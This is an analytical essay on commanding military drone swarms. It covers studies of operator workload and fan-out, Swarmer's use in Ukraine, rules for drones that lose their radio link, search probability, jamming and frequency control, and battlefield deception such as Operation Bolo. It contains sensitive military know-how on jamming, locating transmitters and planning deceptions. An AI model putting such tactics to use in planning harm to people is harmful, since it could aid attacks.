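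People also misjudge how long a drone can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can work by itself and the time its supervisor thinks it can. A nervous supervisor who checks every 30 seconds on drones that could work alone for 60 has a fan-out of 30/10 + 1 = 4, although the drones would allow seven. An overconfident supervisor checks too rarely and leaves drones stuck. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out, and the error grew with the gap between the supervisor's estimate and the robot's real ability. Training and experience with a particular drone could therefore raise fan-out without any change to the drone.

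### Giving orders to groups

All of these calculations treat each drone as needing the operator's attention separately. Experiments on this basis tend to find that one person can control only a modest number of vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one operator controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or up to eight ground vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots to search an area, and the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. But the same paper reports that in some tasks where a person moves a whole swarm, the benefit did not level off.

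Giving an order to a group takes about as long as giving one to a single drone. If a 10-second instruction keeps a group of ten working for 60 seconds, the formula gives seven groups, or 70 drones. The very large figures for swarms come from this calculation, which holds as long as nothing goes wrong with an individual drone.

In practice, the supervisor has two kinds of work. Some of it grows with the number of groups, such as choosing the next task. The rest grows with the number of drones, such as dealing with one that is stuck or has lost its position. The share of time that the supervisor is busy is roughly

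(number of groups × share of time per group) + (number of drones × share of time per drone).

Suppose 100 drones fly in five groups, each group needs 10 seconds of attention out of every 70, and each drone needs 10 seconds of individual attention once an hour. The groups take up 71% of the supervisor's time and individual drones take up 28%, so the supervisor is almost fully occupied. If the drones are less reliable and each needs individual attention every 20 minutes, that alone takes up 83% of the supervisor's time, which leaves enough for only one group.

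These figures are invented, but they show why assigning tasks to groups of drones raises the limit without removing it. With good group orders, the fan-out depends mainly on how often individual drones need a person's attention. As the swarm grows, the drones' reliability and the software's ability to handle failures without human help matter more.

### The Fort Campbell exercise

The main field evidence comes from DARPA's final OFFSET exercise in November 2021, where the CCAST team's commander chose tactics from a library and the software picked the vehicles. Adams and colleagues had the commander wear a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Two trained commanders took turns over 12 measured shifts. Four of the shifts were held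 in a hotel conference room because of rain and used only simulated vehicles. On the main field days, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles plus simulated ones.

| Period | Usable scores | Overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, with visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after the visitors left | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |

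The paper gives the total as 3.2%, apparently because it divides the overload scores by the normal scores instead of by all scores. The figure is low either way, which supports the researchers' conclusion that one person can run such a swarm. However, more than half of the overload occurred in two shifts, and those shifts are more informative than the average.

The demonstration on the 16th aimed to get all 91 real vehicles moving at once and keep as many as possible busy while visitors watched. The commander loaded the plan at 10:00 and sent out the first vehicles within seconds. Launching them was easy, but vehicles then blocked one another over the launch area. Normally the commander would have waited for the blockage to clear on its own, but because visitors were watching, the commander started writing new tactics early to get the vehicles moving. The highest score of the day, 70, came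 at 10:07, when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been knocked out.

The longest unbroken overload that day began at 10:43, after most of the visitors had gone, and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. The commander was again finding out how many vehicles were still active, were lost or needed fresh batteries. This resembles what Cummings and Mitchell found with four aircraft. Much of the work of supervising a swarm is finding out what state it is in.

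On the 17th, the mobile network failed repeatedly for the first hour and a half. Each network restart also required restarting every vehicle and the software that relayed orders to them. The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came at about 12:45, when the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles and the commander was trying to issue tactics through a system that kept failing. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the scores stayed mostly in the normal range.

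The real vehicles set out at 13:31 in gusty wind, but the commander's display did not show where they were. Some of the older quadcopters began falling from the sky. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the rest, but the commander could not do so until the display worked again several minutes later. The other commander later said the team had been "flying blind" during a period when it kept giving orders even though position reports were at least half a minute late.

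The number of vehicles was a poor guide to workload across the shifts. The shift with the highest share of overload, 72 of 761 scores, took place in the hotel and used 26 simulated vehicles. The next shift used the same number and had no overload. The comparison is rough because the microphone data were missing that day and the software filled the gap with typical values. Still, it is hard to conclude from these shifts that the 50th or 90th vehicle overwhelmed anyone.

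Both commanders said that selecting vehicles one at a time was a burden. They did this when they could not trust the software to choose. On some shifts it assigned real and simulated drones indiscriminately, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew standing nearby. One commander recalled being "stuck in the mud", unable to think about anything at a higher level. In terms of the calculation above, the commanders were back to supervising individual drones instead of groups, which is unmanageable with a swarm of that size.

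### What the exercise left out

The workload scores are rough. The commander's virtual reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual workload from an older model of one person supervising one large drone. This is a serious gap, since one of the commanders rated vision as the largest part of the job. The noise meter also kept failing. Stress raised the commander's heart rate, which made the physical workload score too high. On the demonstration day, the commander rated stress at seven out of seven 15 minutes before the start, so some of the overload recorded that day was probably due to nerves.

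A workload score also doesn't measure how much the commander missed. A commander can have a comfortable score because everything is going well, or because they haven't noticed that a drone has been stuck behind a building for ten minutes.

The swarm faced no live enemy. Printed tags stood in for enemies and disabled a great many passing drones, but they could not jam the network or react to the swarm. The commander also did not have to judge from a picture whether something was a target. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network could carry few of them. Adams and colleagues expect even a few video feeds to add to the workload.

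The commander also had help from people who watched for safety, changed batteries, revived disabled drones and ran the relay software. A team leader often told the commander which tactic to use and where. Both commanders said these conversations increased their workload, because they had to mentally leave the virtual battlefield, work out what the other person wanted, and then find their place again. The arrangement is realistic, since a real commander would have superiors and neighbouring units on the radio, but it means that one person did not make all the decisions.

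Two commanders are also a very small sample, and both were developers of the system. An ordinary officer with a few weeks of training might do worse, or might do better with a more finished product.

In the last shift, two commanders divided the town between them, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area and 50 simulated ones added later. The commander who wore sensors had no overload in 1,046 scores and said the arrangement made the work easier. The other, who wore no sensors, found it harder because it required more talking and it was not always clear whose orders had caused something near the boundary. The network failed again during this shift, and the commanders deployed only 110 of the vehicles. A second commander may be worth having, but this shift doesn't show that two people can handle twice as many drones.

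### Watching a swarm grow and shrink

Newer experiments are smaller and more controlled. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones as they inspected five city buildings. The pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the city. They could let the drones fly themselves, redraw a route or take over by hand. The researchers stopped the simulation three times in each seven-minute session, hid the display and asked the pilots what was going on, for example how many drones had stopped and why. These questions directly measured the pilots' awareness of the situation, which the Fort Campbell scores could not do.

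| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots kept a fair idea of how the mission was going but lost track of individual drones once the fleet reached somewhere between five and ten. They adapted by reacting only to alarms and no longer trying to improve the routes. One pilot said that with a large fleet the priority was to keep every drone safe.

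Larger fleets still did more in total. Multiplying the last row by the number of drones gives about 198 points for five drones, 382 for ten and 482 for 15. The last five drones added much less than the previous five, but the buildings were worth only 532 points, so the largest fleet may have had little left to inspect. A commander who only wants the buildings inspected could reasonably choose 15 drones and accept knowing less about each one, but that would be a bad choice if the drones carried weapons.

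The researchers also calculated a fan-out of 10.6 drones. On average, each drone needed attention once every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds, and the fan-out is the first number divided by the second. (There is no "+ 1" because the 263 seconds run from one interaction to the next, so they already include the interaction.) Xu and colleagues call this an upper bound and consider five to ten drones the practical range. The rule that operators should be busy no more than 70% of the time would lower the limit to about seven, which fits their results well. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for real flights. One would try ten but would fly the largest fleet, 15 drones, only in a simulator.

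These findings are consistent with those from Fort Campbell. The FleetScape drones each had their own route and problems, while the CCAST commanders could control drones in groups, which two of the FleetScape pilots asked to do. The FleetScape study had only six pilots, so its exact numbers should not carry much weight.

A swarm in combat also changes size as drones crash, run out of power or arrive as reinforcements. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how these changes affect the person watching. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flocking across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw the number of drones stay the same or change by two at a time, while the other 18 saw it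 change by 4 to 16.

After the swarm shrank slightly, people tended to rate the effort as high as or higher than when it had been that size all along, seemingly because some of the strain of the larger swarm stayed with them. After it grew slightly, they rated the effort the same or lower. This pattern disappeared from the ratings after large changes, but accuracy fell after large increases and rose after large decreases. If these results hold for real operators, losing a few drones would bring a commander some relief, but less than the smaller number suggests, and a commander who suddenly receives many more drones would probably miss things for a while.

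That condition is doubtful. The viewers gave no orders, and real software could usually report a missing drone by itself, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. They report no significance tests and describe the results for small changes as modest. Their explanation for the large changes, that a shock resets the viewer's mind, is also weak. They hypothesized that bigger jumps would move the workload ratings further from normal, but the ratings moved closer to normal. A reset could explain this, but so could noise in a small sample.

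Hiding or idling part of a swarm may not help much either. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people felt time pass at about the same rate whenever several robots were active, regardless of the exact number. When only one was active, time seemed to pass more slowly and people were less absorbed in the task. Researchers use these feelings as signs of engagement, and the paper concludes that a system cannot control them by switching off some of the robots.

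### Crews in Ukraine

Swarms used in war are much smaller than those at Fort Campbell. The best-known case is Swarmer, whose software lets a few armed drones decide among themselves which attacks first. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* cites a Ukrainian officer whose unit usually sends three drones on a mission. Some missions have used as many as eight, and tests have reached 25. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, describes the common formation as one reconnaissance drone and two that carry small bombs.

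Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that the software had reduced the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. This is a vendor's figure, though a large saving is plausible. With three drones, a crew of three is one person per drone, down from three people per drone if the old crew of nine also flew three. That reduction would be very useful to an army short of soldiers, but it is far from one person directing a hundred drones. Even with eight drones, the same crew would have fewer than three drones per person.

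Swarmer (2026) stated in a press release that its platform had "supported" more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. Kupriienko told Defense One in September 2025 that the figure was more than 70,000, while Straight Arrow News reported more than 10,000 missions for the company's systems. These sources may be counting different things. A mission that the software supported may not have involved a swarm, and the officer's own unit had used the system only a little more than a hundred times in a year. The 100,000 missions suggest that the software works well enough for soldiers to keep using it, but they are very weak evidence of how many drones one person can supervise.

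Claims about fan-out often run together the launching of drones, the supervision of drones in flight and the approval of attacks. These are different amounts of work:

| | Launching | Supervising | Approving attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Campbell | One commander started a prepared plan with a few signals | One commander, with a support team, watched over dozens of vehicles | Printed tags stood in for targets |
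| FleetScape | One pilot started up to 15 simulated drones | One pilot lost track of details beyond five | None |
| Swarmer in Ukraine | A crew of three usually sends three drones | The same crew follows the mission | The operator orders each strike |

Launching drones scales better than supervising them or approving their targets. One of the Fort Campbell commanders said prepared plans took fairly little work, although the moment of launch was nerve-racking because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. How many drones one person can supervise depends on how well the drones operate without help. Approval hardly scales if a person has to examine every target, because ten drones that find ten targets require ten decisions, whether they fly as one group or separately. In the Ukrainian missions, the operator works from targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and with only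 two bombers there is seldom a long queue. If a crew with 100 armed drones still had to examine every target, it would need more people or would have to spend less time on each one.

Swarmer is working towards swarms of more than 100 drones, according to DroneXL (2025). Ukrainian officers said that early on, the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network. Radio capacity could therefore limit the size of a swarm before the operator's attention does.

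## Commanding reconnaissance and jamming when the radio link fails

A commander can correct a poor order within seconds over a working radio link, but once the link fails, the drones have only the order they left with. An enemy may jam the link, a hill may block it, or the commander may have ordered radio silence to keep the drones hidden. All three are likely in reconnaissance and electronic warfare, so before launch the commander has to answer the questions that would otherwise come up over the radio.

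### What a reconnaissance order has to settle

Armies have long sent out scouts who could not report for hours. The Company Leader's *What Is Commander's Reconnaissance Guidance?* (2019) describes Jenkins, a scout who has confirmed that the enemy is in the area he is watching but must wait to report it until the next "communications window", a period when he can use the radio. The U.S. Army's reconnaissance manual expects the commander of such scouts to give them the focus and tempo of the reconnaissance, the conditions for starting or breaking off a fight, and the conditions for leaving a position.

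A swarm needs much the same guidance in more detail, because it lacks a trained scout's understanding of what makes a report useful. The commander has to specify the question to answer, the area to cover, how certain and recent a report must be, and what risks the drones may take to get it.

The drones have finished when they have answered the question. One good picture of the roadway may be enough to answer "Can trucks still cross the bridge?", whereas "Watch the bridge" has no end and could lead the drones to send hundreds of pictures. The area needs a boundary and, if possible, an indication of where in it the drones will probably find the answer.

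Certainty is harder to specify, because detecting an object is different from recognising it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives the example of the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar picks up ships as well as icebergs. The patrol flies overlapping sweeps so that it normally detects each object at least twice and can tell ships from icebergs by their course and speed. However, an aircraft that covers the same water twice covers less water overall.

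Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, gives a rule for how strong the evidence should be before a detector declares a target. Applied to a drone, the rule is to report when what it sees is at least K times as likely with a target present as without one, where

K = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p)/p

and p is the chance, before looking, that a target is there. Suppose that one patch of woodland in 100 hides a truck, and that missing a truck costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. K is then 1/20 × 99, or about 5. Evidence of that strength still leaves only a 5% chance that the truck is real. Reporting it makes sense if the commander will just send another drone for a closer look. If the commander will fire at once, a false alarm may cost 20 times as much as a miss, and the same rule requires 95% certainty. So the drones need to know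 what the commander will do with a report before they can judge whether it is certain enough.

Repeated looks help distinguish real targets from false ones. Forrest describes a rule under which a sonar operator declares a target only after at least three positive looks out of five. If each look detects a real target 70% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time (invented figures), the rule detects 84% of real targets and gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the looks are independent, but five pictures of the same decoy from the same angle are not.

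How fresh a report must be depends on what it describes. A bridge that stood yesterday is probably still standing, but a truck that can drive at 30 km/h in any direction could be anywhere within 20 square km after five minutes and within 314 square km after 20 minutes, because the area grows with the square of the time. The commander should set an age limit for each kind of report, and each report should carry both the observation time and the sending time. Otherwise, an hour-old observation will look current when a drone has had to wait for its communications window to send it.

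The risk of reconnaissance depends partly on its tempo. According to The Company Leader's *Understanding the tempo of reconnaissance* (2019), rapid and forceful reconnaissance suits information that scouts can gather quickly, but the scouts must be willing to fight because they are not hiding. Unarmed drones can't fight, so their commander has to decide how many the swarm may lose and whether staying hidden matters more than getting information quickly.

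### What coordination adds to a search

Suppose that ten drones search 100 square km for a parked truck. Each flies at 40 km/h for one hour and notices anything within 100 metres on either side, which gives it a sweep width of 0.2 km. If the drones wander at random, the chance that at least one of them finds the truck is

P = 1 − exp(−nwvt/A) = 1 − exp(−10 × 0.2 × 40 × 1/100) = 1 − exp(−0.8) = 0.55

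where n is the number of drones, w the sweep width, v the speed, t the time and A the area. The formula assumes that the truck stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area.

The Coast Guard derives this by cutting the flight path into short pieces. The ten drones sweep 80 square km in total, counting ground twice if they sweep it twice. A piece that sweeps 1 square km has a 99% chance of missing the truck. The chance that all 80 pieces miss is 0.99 to the 80th power, or about 0.45, so the chance of finding the truck is about 0.55. Smaller pieces bring the result closer to the exponential formula.

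If the drones fly in lanes that never overlap, they sweep 80 different square kilometres and find the truck with probability 0.80. In this example, drones wandering at random would need twice the speed, sweep width or numbers to do as well.

| Ten drones searching 100 square km for one hour | Chance of finding the truck |
|---|---|
| Random paths | 0.55 |
| Perfect lanes, with a sensor that weakens with distance | 0.68 |
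| Perfect lanes, with a perfect sensor | 0.80 |
| Random paths, with twice the speed or sweep width | 0.80 |
| Perfect lanes and a perfect sensor, with 25% more speed or sweep width | 1.00 |

The 0.80 is an upper limit because it assumes a sensor that sees everything up to 100 metres and nothing beyond, which no real sensor does. The second row uses the Coast Guard's traditional model of a lookout in an aircraft, who is less likely to notice an object the farther it is from the flight path. On that model, ten coordinated drones do the work of about 14 uncoordinated ones. Nobody had confirmed the model for any real situation when the Coast Guard published its account of it, so the 0.68 is only a rough guide.

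The benefit of coordination also depends on how much of the area the drones can sweep. It is greatest when the commander has just enough drones to sweep the area once. Perfect lanes would then make detection certain, while random paths would give a 63% chance. A single drone would have about an 8% chance either way, and 30 drones would already have a 91% chance on random paths.

Jamming can remove the benefit of coordinated search lanes. According to the Coast Guard, once the typical error in a searcher's position relative to the object is as large as the sweep width, planners should use the random search formula, even if the planned lanes are perfect. For the ten drones, that is an error of 200 metres. A swarm that loses GPS and has no other accurate way to navigate may drift that far, so that its lanes overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. An object that moves unpredictably has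 a similar effect. Good coordination therefore depends on good navigation, which is part of platform quality.

Better information is another substitute for better drones. Suppose the commander has good reason to think there is a 0.8 probability that the truck is in the northern half of the area. Under Forrest's method for dividing search effort, about 93% of the flying would be in the north and 7% in the south. Even with random paths in each half, the chance of finding the truck rises from 0.55 to 0.64.

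If the commander has the halves the wrong way round, and the truck is in the south with probability 0.8, the same plan succeeds with probability 0.24, which is worse than if the drones had ignored the information. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) makes the general point that the standard "optimal" search plan, which underlies the Coast Guard's planning software, maximises the chance of detection calculated from the planner's beliefs. *On the true detection probability* (2023) described the problem of finding a plan that maximises the true chance at every moment as still unsolved.

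### What the commander decides in electronic warfare

In electronic warfare, too, the commander starts with a purpose, such as stopping an enemy's radars from working together for ten minutes while other aircraft pass, or listening to the enemy's radios to find a headquarters. These two aims conflict if they involve the same transmitter, because a listener learns little from a radio that friendly forces are jamming.

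Under US doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the commander first issues guidance and priorities. Units must then ask a central staff for authority to transmit or for frequencies reserved for listening. The staff combines the requests into one plan and issues operating instructions once the commander approves it. Planning is centralized because one unit's jamming can disrupt another's radios, which the doctrine calls a "friendly fire" electromagnetic attack. Units keep some freedom in carrying out the plan because conditions change quickly.

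The commander protects friendly radios with a list of frequencies that jammers must leave alone. *The Joint Restricted Frequency List*, an appendix to an older US manual, describes the list as organized by time and place, so a frequency may be off limits at one time or place and open to jamming at another. *Control Mechanisms*, from US Army training material, defines three classes of entry. Nobody may jam a taboo frequency, although the commander can lift the ban for a set period. Protected frequencies are those that friendly forces need for a current or planned operation. Guarded frequencies are enemy frequencies that friendly forces are exploiting for information.

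The same training material describes on-off control, in which a central authority can start or stop jamming immediately. This works badly with a drone that has lost its link, because the drone can't receive the order to stop. The drone's own jamming may even have cut the link.

A jammer fills a frequency with noise so that a receiver can't pick out the intended signal. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a swarm's controller is 10 km away and one of the drones carries a jammer as powerful as the controller's transmitter, a drone 100 metres from the jammer receives the noise 10,000 times more strongly than its orders. Even if the jammer uses a neighbouring frequency, a small leak into the controller's frequency may drown out the orders. The commander can separate the jamming from the messages by frequency, time or distance, but each option limits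 what the swarm can do.

Timing also matters because an enemy whose radios suddenly fail will probably suspect an attack. Jamming therefore has to start early enough to give protection, but not so early that it warns the enemy.

Any transmission, even a routine status report, also helps an enemy find the swarm. Receivers in two places can each measure the direction of a signal, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. Short messages don't fully solve this. Brintzenhofe's *Deriving Effective Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals* shows how to calculate a sweep width for a passive receiver that searches for occasional signals, and notes that almost every type of target emits some. An enemy can therefore apply the same calculation to a search for the drones' radio signals while the drones look for the truck.

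Many swarms still rely heavily on radio. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters relay pictures from above snowy forests to operators on the ground. Continuous video is very useful to a platoon, but it uses a lot of radio capacity and gives an enemy plenty of signal to detect.

Silent drones that agreed on their lanes before take-off keep most of the benefit of coordination, but if one crashes, no other drone takes over its lane. Losing one of the ten drones at the start lowers the chance of finding the truck from 0.80 to 0.72. The swarm would have to lose three drones before it did about as badly as ten wandering at random. Silence therefore seems worthwhile for a search this short, but less so when the commander needs the answer immediately or when new information is likely to change the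 plan.

### What to settle before contact is lost

The drones first need a way to recognise that they have lost contact, because hearing nothing is normal on a silent mission. Communications windows like the one Jenkins waited for can provide one. If the drones expect a short message every 30 minutes, the commander can tell them to treat two missed messages as a lost link. A shorter limit would set off the emergency rules whenever a drone flew behind a hill, and a longer one would leave the drones acting on old orders.

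The commander then has four basic choices for what happens next:

| Rule | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The task will stay useful without new orders, as in searching a fixed area | The reason for the task may have disappeared |
| Hold | The interruption will probably be short | Circling uses up the battery and gives an enemy time to find the drone |
| Return | The information on board is worth more than further observation | Nobody watches the area, and the drone may lead an enemy to its launch site |
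| Hand over | Another drone or commander still has a link | Each side may think that the other has the task |

A commander can combine these by telling a drone to hold for five minutes, then continue until its battery reaches a set level, and then return. The right combination depends on the purpose. Suppose the drones watching the silent coast in the earlier example see a boat land, try to report it and find that the link is down. The order to continue would keep them over the beach, unable to report the landing. An order to return would deliver the news but leave the coast unwatched. With three drones, it is probably best for one to fly back until its radio works while the other two stay, but software will do this only if somebody has planned for it.

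A partial failure can be more confusing than a complete one. The drones may still receive signals from one another but not from the commander, or the swarm may split into two groups that can't communicate. Under a rule that surviving drones take over the work of missing ones, each group will treat the other as missing and try to cover the whole coast. A simpler rule, such as keeping to the original stretches for the next hour, wastes less effort because both groups can follow it without communicating.

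The commander also has to decide which permissions end when contact is lost. Permission to fly and observe inside the agreed area can usually continue. Permission to jam should end at a fixed time, because the list of restricted frequencies changes with time and place, and a drone out of contact won't receive updates. Permission to attack raises harder questions about advance approval, but it needs at least an expiry time.

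These limits are more reliable if the software that plans the mission can't change them. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the American company MSBAI that has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Learned models propose actions, and a separate set of fixed rules checks each consequential action against hard limits before the system carries it out. The system builds on an older design that hands control to a simpler, verified program when the main one nears a safety limit. An expiry time or a map boundary would suit such a check well, because a drone can apply both without a radio. The system also relies on a human override, which would not work if the link were lost.

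### DARPA's trials and newer programmes

DARPA tested many of these ideas in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. Earlier drones that lost contact went back to their last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). This is the simplest form of the "continue" rule, and it fails if anything important has changed. CODE's software instead let a group of aircraft share information and adjust the plan among themselves.

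DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma, Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off or degraded communications and GPS for extended periods. The aircraft still followed the intent of the mission plan, and searched for, located and engaged targets behind simulated air defences. Some of the targets were "pop-up" targets that had not been in the plan.

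The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft. Over four runs, the team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to test how the drones responded. Like CCAST, CODE used ready-made tactics, so operators could create new ones fairly easily between missions. DARPA then passed the software to the Navy.

CODE is good evidence that a group of aircraft can do something more useful than repeat an old plan when its link fails. It is weaker evidence of how such a group would perform in war, because DARPA published no success rates and the threats were simulated. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to carry the software, although the team scaled the simulated threats to match. The 2018 tests also left open a question about command, because a commander who lets aircraft engage a pop-up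 target without live direction has in effect approved an attack on something nobody had seen when the order was given.

Ukraine has since provided far more experience, but outsiders can check little of it. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that many of the 100,000 combat missions that Swarmer's software has supported took place under persistent electronic warfare and without satellite navigation. They don't say how many, or compare the results with those of missions flown without jamming, so readers can't tell from the figure which lost-link rules work best.

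Other programmes are trying to improve what drones can recognise by themselves. Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026) reports that Britain's defence ministry opened a Ukrainian collection of more than six million object detections to companies that train AI models for drone swarms. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* describes plans that include a network of sensors and drones along NATO's eastern border that would use AI to track threats. Better onboard recognition would help a drone that has lost its link, because the drone could send a short report or none at all instead of video for a person to interpret.

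### Acting faster on bad information

Drones that can keep operating without a link will also act on any mistakes in the information they took with them. Fink and Westlake argue that autonomy does not make up for unreliable information and "can accelerate the consequences", because a commander may have little chance to correct faulty intelligence after the drones have reached defended airspace and started to lose their links. People therefore have to check, locate and update the information before the drones leave.

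Fink and Westlake propose that NATO define "decision-grade intelligence" for autonomous systems, a minimum standard of accuracy, freshness and verification for the information behind an operational decision. Ukrainian forces already have practical thresholds of this kind, but many are specific to one unit, system or type of mission. Fink and Westlake want NATO to study these thresholds and turn them into common standards.

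The search for the truck supports the argument up to a point. When the commander mistook the less likely half of the area for the more likely one, the swarm's chance of success fell to 0.24, and nothing in the drones' performance would have revealed the error. But with twice as many drones, or drones twice as fast, Forrest's method sends more of them to the supposedly unlikely half, and the chance of success rises to 0.66. In reconnaissance, speed can help a force discover that its information was wrong. The warning applies much more strongly to attacks, because a drone that quickly strikes the wrong building can't correct the mistake by searching again.

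A single standard would be difficult to write because the required certainty depends on the consequences of being wrong, as Forrest's rule shows. A 5% chance may justify a second look, while an attack needs a much higher probability. A report about a bridge can also be older than one about a truck and still be acceptable. A useful NATO standard would probably have to set different thresholds for different actions and targets, and specify what a drone should do if its information becomes too old during flight.

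It would also have to separate two kinds of information that the proposal combines: training data and current information about the target area. Swarmer plans to train its software to recognise military equipment using data from Molfar Intelligence, a private Ukrainian company. Such data, like the British-Ukrainian collection, can help a drone distinguish a tank from a tractor, but it can't show that the tank left ten minutes ago or that a family has moved into the building next door.

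Fink and Westlake have a commercial interest in the proposal. They write that "we develop these systems", and Schwab Network's *Swarmer (SWMR) CEO on Drone & Software Growth Amid 600% Post-IPO Rally* (2026) identifies Fink as Swarmer's co-founder and US chief executive. They name competing products and say that NATO need not choose one company's solution, but they use Swarmer's partnership with Molfar as their example and ask NATO to make linking verified intelligence to autonomous platforms a standard requirement. Molfar Intelligence (2026) said in its press release on the partnership that the two companies would jointly approach government procurement agencies with the combination.

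The argument that bad information is dangerous doesn't depend on who makes it, but the claim that the Swarmer–Molfar approach reduces the danger needs independent evidence. The companies have published no measurements of how much Molfar's data improves Swarmer's software. Their agreement was a memorandum of understanding, and the release included a warning to investors that it might not lead to a final contract or a working product.

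## Commanding deception, and being deceived

Intelligence can also be wrong because an enemy planted it, and a commander may want to use drones to mislead the enemy too. Deception is harder to specify in an order than reconnaissance or jamming, because it succeeds only if someone on the other side reaches a false conclusion and acts on it.

### How a deception works

A deception starts with something the commander wants the enemy to do, such as sending reserves to the wrong valley. It needs an enemy decision-maker who can order that action, a false story that makes the order seem sensible, signs that support the story, and feedback on whether the decision-maker is acting on it.

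Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, gives a small example from a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. In January 2025, the Ukrainians didn't know whether Russian soldiers had taken a trench that Ukrainian troops were due to occupy the next day, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command post for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and checking the trench.

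Here the decision-maker was whoever commanded the Russians on the spot. The story was that a Ukrainian was in the trench with them, and the radio call was the sign. The drone supplied the feedback, which was the purpose of the deception because the search showed who held the trench.

Some deceptions are meant only to leave the enemy unsure, with too many possibilities to check. Others are meant to convince the enemy of something false. To do this, planners need to know what the enemy already believes, because it is far easier to confirm a belief than to change it. War on the Rocks, an American defence outlet, calls this Magruder's principle.

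### Operation Bolo

Operation Bolo, an American air ambush over North Vietnam on 2 January 1967, exploited a belief of this kind. American F-105 bombers flew predictable routes, and North Vietnamese MiG-21 fighters attacked them while avoiding their escorts. Colonel Robin Olds proposed sending F-4 Phantom fighters disguised as the bombers. The disguise was meant to convince the ground controllers who directed the MiGs that they were seeing an ordinary bombing raid.

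The Phantoms flew the bombers' routes at the same heights and speeds, in the same rigid formation, and used the same radio jargon. They also carried jamming pods that normally only the F-105s had, so that they would look the same electronically. They kept the call signs of fighter patrols, which were the names of American cars, but this one flaw in the disguise doesn't seem to have given them away.

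When Olds arrived above thick cloud and saw no MiGs, he could not tell whether the deception had failed. Their controllers had delayed take-off by about 15 minutes because of the weather. When the MiGs finally came up through the cloud, the deception had brought about the fight Olds wanted, but the Phantoms still had to win it. The Americans claimed to have shot down seven MiGs (Vietnamese records show five) and lost no aircraft.

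### What a swarm adds

Olds needed dozens of crewed aircraft to imitate one raid. A swarm can produce many false signs at less cost and without risking pilots. Small drones can carry reflectors that make them look bigger on radar, or radios that imitate a headquarters. Groups of drones can also pretend to attack several places at once, and the commander can wait to see how the enemy reacts before choosing where to make the real attack.

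The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* includes a fictional battle in which a unit under drone attack has scattered unmanned radios over empty ground. An officer waits a couple of minutes and then has them transmit at random, as if troops there were responding to the attack. The officer waits because transmissions that began before the drones arrived would not look like a response.

### Why the purpose is hard to delegate

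Suppose a commander plans to cross a river in the south and wants the enemy to keep its reserves in the north. "Make them think we are crossing in the north" would give a staff officer a clear enough purpose, but it is a poor order for a swarm, even one that can search or jam very well by itself.

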